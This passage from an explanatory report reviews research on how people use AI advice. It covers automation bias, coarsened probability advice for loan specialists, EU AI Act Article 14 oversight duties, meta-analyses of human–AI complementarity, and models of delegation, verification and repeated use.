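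The instruction made almost no difference. People told to be sceptical accepted 44.2% of wrong advice and 85.1% of correct advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. If anything, the advice improved performance slightly less for those told to be sceptical.

The instruction failed to create distrust, so this result doesn't show that distrust is useless. During the task, both groups reported similar levels of trust and distrust in the AI. Their ratings did change when the advice got much worse, and trust stayed low after the advice improved again. Yet their performance returned to its earlier level, so they seem to have gone back to using advice they still said they trusted less. Participants who trusted the AI more gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice.

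A reminder shown throughout the task may work better than one shown only at the start. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and others in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance on a chatbot. But the word "Verify" beside each prompt did not help the students in Skitka's study.

Professionals may respond differently. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. Such encouragement is more useful to people who know enough to judge the advice. Loan officers know what to look for in an application, whereas someone who hasn't worked out the rules for sorting shapes has no good way to check what the AI recommends.

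### Giving people less information

Another approach changes the AI's advice, rather than people's beliefs, so that mistaken beliefs do less harm. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 US loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real past loan applications for 10 cents per correct decision. Each specialist judged ten applications without AI and ten with each of four kinds of AI advice. The AI estimated the probability that the applicant would repay on time, using all the information the specialist had and more.

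| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists did best when they learned only whether the probability was above 50%. They also decided about 7% faster than when they saw the exact number.

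Less information can sometimes help. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, or odds of 3 to 2. The specialist dislikes something in the application and treats it as separate evidence that halves the odds, although the AI has already taken it into account. The odds fall to 3 to 4, or 43%, and the specialist wrongly denies the loan. Now suppose the specialist learns only that the probability is above 50%, and that 80% of such applicants repay. Halving these odds of 4 to 1 leaves 2 to 1, or 67%, so the specialist approves the loan.

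Replacing an exact probability with coarser advice can also do harm. A very doubtful specialist might approve if told that the AI's probability is 95%, but not if told only that it is above 50%. So whether coarser advice helps depends on how people misuse the exact number. The fact-checkers in Agarwal's study did about as well with a three-level signal as with full probabilities.

The loan specialists' mistakes came mainly from their beliefs about how likely each applicant was to repay. They usually acted consistently on their estimates, approving applicants they gave more than a 50% chance of repaying and denying the rest. But they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application when making those estimates.

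Even the best version left most of the problem unsolved. Following the AI every time would have been right in 82% of cases. When specialists saw the exact probability, they overruled about 12 more right recommendations than wrong ones per 100 decisions. With the 50% cut-off, they still overruled about eight more. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered a choice, only 45 specialists preferred a simple yes or no, while 69 preferred the exact probability and 35 preferred no AI at all.

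### Knowing more about AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined whether people who know more about AI in general are better at using it. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, and some received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The study also measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

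If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introduction to AI could make some people worse at using it by replacing their caution with overconfidence. The consultants trained to use GPT-4 may be an example, since they seemed to do worse on the misleading business case than those who had GPT-4 without training. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign how much people knew about AI. People who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or more used to checking evidence, so teaching others the same facts might not have the same effect.

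### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require the makers of some AI systems to address automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Makers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, overrule them, stop them, and remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

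These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts.

The experiments suggest that awareness alone will not be enough. Peters and Scharlau's instruction reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by less than two percentage points. Skitka's lesson on omission and commission errors came closer to what Article 14 describes, but it helped students only with wrong prompts, not with events the aid had missed. However, these were short lessons for students and volunteers. A company could train its staff regularly, using examples of the system's real mistakes.

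The requirement that people understand a system's limits may do more good if makers meet it with information about particular cases. This information helped Behzad's participants make better decisions, while knowing the AI's overall accuracy barely helped. But warnings that miss half of an AI's mistakes can make people more likely to trust the mistakes that have no warning, so makers would need to test how people use the warnings as well as whether they understand them.

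Article 14 mentions only the danger of relying too much on an AI. The loan specialists, and the recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate, lost more by overruling good advice than they gained by catching mistakes. Someone in their position who was aware of automation bias could take it as one more reason to overrule the AI.

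## How often people with AI beat the better of the two

The loan specialists did worse than their AI would have done alone, while Behzad's participants did slightly better than their AI when they saw its confidence scores. A few cases like these can't show which outcome is typical, so researchers have pooled the results of many experiments.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

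Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and her colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A g of 0.5 means one group's average was better by half a standard deviation.

| People with AI compared with | g | 95% interval |
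|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but on average, measured results were worse when people and AI worked together than when the better of the two worked alone.

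The average doesn't show how often people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments, not chance. With so much variation, many experiments can show a gain even though the average is a loss.

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between it and the result for decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or document and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, so the overall average is a poor guide to creative work.

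How well people did with the AI, compared with the better of the two, depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

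Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. But the same pattern can appear without a difference in judgement. Suppose people accept the AI's answer in half of the disagreements where it is right, and reject it in 80% of those where it is wrong. In the worked example near the start of this report, a person who is right 70% of the time and has an 80% accurate AI would then score 79.2%, just below the AI alone. If the person were 80% accurate and the AI 70%, the person would score 82.2% with the AI, better than either alone. Favouring their own answers does people less harm when those answers are usually right.

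### Newer AI and the choice of experiments

The meta-analysis mostly covers AI systems that predate today's chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. This could have meant that people were getting more out of newer systems.

A larger synthesis of work on generative AI does not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that updates as new studies appear, finds that people with AI do better than people alone by g = 0.53, based on 1,955 comparisons. It also finds that they do worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval overlaps the 2024 one, so the loss has not clearly grown. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether people added anything to the AI.

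Better AI can make this average worse even if people use it as well as before. The 2024 figures were −0.54 when the AI was better alone and +0.46 when people were. As a rough illustration, those figures would give an average of −0.24 if the AI were better in 70% of comparisons and −0.44 if it were better in 90%.

The average also depends on which experiments researchers choose to run. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback.

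With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.12), while without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Learning that an AI is usually more accurate than they are can also lead people to match its accuracy without exceeding it.

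Most of the pooled experiments gave people a finished answer to accept or reject. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who could interact with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points. They improved even when the AI scored below the typical person, and even on problems it could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. In a second set of data, where people only received advice, they gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong. However, the paper measures "synergy" against people working alone, so the gain does not by itself show that people with AI beat the AI alone.

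A formula can often combine human and AI judgments better than a person does. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined the diagnoses of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes. Combining the diagnoses this way didn't require anyone to decide when to believe the AI. When a formula succeeds and people fail, people are making poor use of the useful information they have.

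### New information minus misuse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a theory on this distinction. For common measures of error, such as the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, they prove that

effect of the AI = value of its new information − loss from misuse

The value of new information is how much a person's average error would fall if they combined the AI's output with their own information perfectly. This value can be close to zero even for a very accurate AI, if the AI only repeats what the person already knows. The loss from misuse is the extra error that results from combining the two imperfectly. If this loss is larger than the value of the new information, the person's average error is higher with the AI than without it.

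To see when this happens, Amin and colleagues imagine that a person and an AI each see some of a large set of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each of them is but treats all of the AI's information as new, like a doctor who counts a shadow on a scan twice because both she and the AI saw it.

Measure the strength of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose the person's clues have a strength of 1, their general knowledge before seeing any clues also has a strength of 1, and the AI's clues have a strength of a. The average squared errors are then

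- person alone: 1/2
- AI alone: 1 / (1 + a)
- person with AI: 1 / (2 + a) + 2λa / (2 + a)²

The last term is the loss from overlap, which comes from both less new information and double counting. The next table separates the two for an AI exactly as good as the person (a = 1), as percentages of the person's error when working alone.

| Overlap | Value of new information | Loss from misuse | Reduction in error |
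|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 22.2% |
| 60% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 7.5% | −2.2% |

At 80% overlap, the person does worse with the AI than without it, even though they judge correctly how good each of them is. They misjudge only how much of the AI's evidence they have already seen.

How the best arrangement changes as the AI improves depends on the overlap. These thresholds come from putting the same strengths into Amin and colleagues' formulas.

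| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | a below 2.56 | a above 2.56 |
| Intermediate (60%) | a below 0.4 | a from 0.4 to 1.21 | a above 1.21 |
| High (80%) | a below 1 | Never | a above 1 |

When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it offers is new. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm until its new information outweighs the double counting of shared information. With high overlap, the person and the AI should never work together, and the AI should take over as soon as it is better than the person.

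Amin and colleagues conclude that handing the task to the AI eventually becomes the best choice at any level of overlap. This assumes that people never learn to use the AI better. If they combined its information with their own perfectly, the AI alone would never beat them, because they would have everything it had and more. The conclusion also assumes that the AI can keep improving. In the model, the AI improves by using more of the clues it has access to, and it may run out of clues before working alone becomes the best choice.

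The theory could explain why people with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people alone, but the meta-analysis doesn't test this because it didn't sort the experiments by overlap. The model leaves out other kinds of misuse, such as the radiologists' tendency to give the AI too little weight. Amin and colleagues leave learning and how to measure overlap to future work.

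### When checking takes effort

A worker may also use an AI badly because checking its output isn't worth the effort to them. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker weighs each option's chance of success against the effort it takes.

In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so the ten-percentage-point difference is worth 1.4. A worker who is too poor at spotting errors to bother checking will therefore use the AI if doing the task by hand takes effort worth more than 1.4.

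The worker decides based on the success rate they believe the AI has, so, as with the comparison rule, a small change in belief can completely change what they do. A worker who thinks the rate is 70% will delegate if the effort is worth more than 0.7, while one who thinks it is 60% will delegate only if it is worth more than 2.1. If the effort is worth 1, a worker with the correct belief does every task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. One who overrates the AI by five percentage points delegates every task and succeeds 65% of the time.

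Workers can harm their employer by delegating to an AI even when they know how accurate it is. If the effort saved is worth 1.8 to them, a worker who knows that the AI is right 65% of the time will delegate, because they value the saved effort more than the lost accuracy. Their employer, who cares more about success, is worse off. If the same worker thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, they would do the task by hand and succeed more often. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters also implied that underrating an AI could raise accuracy.

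Checking the AI's work can make delegation worthwhile for both the worker and the employer. If the worker redoes every task in which they find an error, they have to catch about 38% of the AI's errors to match their unaided success rate. If they catch half, they succeed 78% of the time. A worker who overrates the AI is less likely to catch enough errors, because they expect fewer and see less reason to look for them.

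In the model, a worker who checks can miss an error but never rejects a correct answer. This is a serious omission, because the loan specialists and the recruiters with the 85% AI lost most by overruling good advice. Workers in the model also don't learn, so one who overrates the AI keeps overrating it however often it fails.

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities with data from one clinician who read chest X-rays. With AI, the clinician's average time fell from 173 to 117 seconds, and the share of cases in which every finding matched the experts' fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The drop in accuracy was only two cases out of 38, so it is weak evidence that the clinician gave up accuracy to save effort.

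### Students looking for machine-written news

If the model is right, people's beliefs about an AI should affect how much they rely on it, and its actual quality should determine whether relying on it helps. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured both in an experiment at Osaka University. They gave 87 students 30 Japanese news articles, some written partly or wholly by GPT-2, an early language model. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, received an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, and then gave a final estimate.

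Advice from GPT-4 and from other students was almost equally accurate, with average errors of 27.9 and 28.1 percentage points. But students moved 59% of the way towards GPT-4's estimates and only 33% of the way towards another student's. Fu and Hanaki also asked the students whether AI or people would be more accurate at the task. Students gave more weight to advice from the source they had rated higher.

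They answered this question after the task, so their experience of the advice could have affected their answers. In further sessions with 133 students in 2025, Fu and Hanaki asked it beforehand and found a similar link between belief and reliance. Some of these students received advice from linguists and moved 55% of the way towards it, compared with 51% for advice from GPT-4. Yet the linguists' estimates were less accurate, off by about 31 points compared with about 28 for GPT-4's, though the linguists had not been paid for accuracy.

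Fu and Hanaki had collected 24 answers from GPT-4 for each article and showed each student one of them at random, so the quality of the advice varied by chance. Better advice improved students' estimates more, especially when they gave it a lot of weight. This agrees with the model, but it is partly arithmetic, since someone who moves most of the way towards an estimate will gain more if it is good and lose more if it is bad.

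The evidence that beliefs cause reliance is weaker, because Fu and Hanaki measured beliefs and did not assign them at random. Unlike the workers in the model, the students also didn't switch sharply between ignoring and following the advice. They could move part of the way toward it, and doing so took no effort, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the model about checking.

It may have helped the students that they could move their estimates part of the way toward the advice, which a person answering a yes/no question can't do. When two estimates miss in different directions, a number between them can be closer to the truth than both. With GPT-4's advice, the students' average error fell from 29.7 to 26.6 points, which was also lower than the advice's own error. With advice from other students, it fell from 28.7 to 27.3, again lower than the error of the advice.

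### Whether beating both is the right test

These studies use complementarity as the measure of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it is a poor standard on its own because it lacks a clear theoretical basis and can be measured only once the right answers are known. A doctor, for example, can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI's advice about a current patient.

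The complementarity test also compares accuracy only in relative terms. A person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right 53% of the time would pass by scoring 55% together, though that is too low to rely on. A person and an AI who score 96% together would fail if the AI scored 97% alone. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients or applicants. And the test ignores the size of the gain and the effort it takes, so a tiny improvement counts even if people spend twice as long on every case.

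Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, along with others, such as whether it still works after the AI changes. They also want researchers to report how much time and effort each gain takes.

This is a good argument against judging a system by complementarity alone, but an organisation deciding whether to keep a person involved still needs the comparison with the better of the two. If the AI does better alone, the organisation should be able to say what the person adds, such as fairness or someone to answer for the decision. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is more relevant, and the pooled results for that comparison are clearly positive.

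### What a single session misses

Another objection is that people's behaviour may change as they keep using an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility.

They define four effects to measure. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time if they never use an AI, 78% the first time they use one, 74% after using it for a month, and 66% if they then lose access to it.

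| Effect | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | +8 points |
| Habituation | Use after a month with first use | −4 points |
| Global | Use after a month with no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | Losing access after a month with no use | −4 points |

A short experiment would show the gain of 8 points but miss what happens later. A longer trial can also be misleading if it randomly gives the same doctor the AI for some patients and not for others. After a month, such a trial might show 74% with the AI and 66% without it, again a gain of 8 points, even though the doctors are only 4 points better than if they had never had the AI. The Dane County bail trial similarly alternated between cases in which the judge saw the score and cases in which the judge didn't. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the score in some cases affected the judge's later decisions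 and found no sign that it did, but they acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Habituation could also improve people's decisions if they learn which of the AI's answers to doubt, as Berger and colleagues hope, but they might instead stop checking, as operators of reliable automation often have. Wang and Baiocchi propose trials in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. This design can separate all four effects, though its estimates may be less precise than those of simpler trials with the same number of people.
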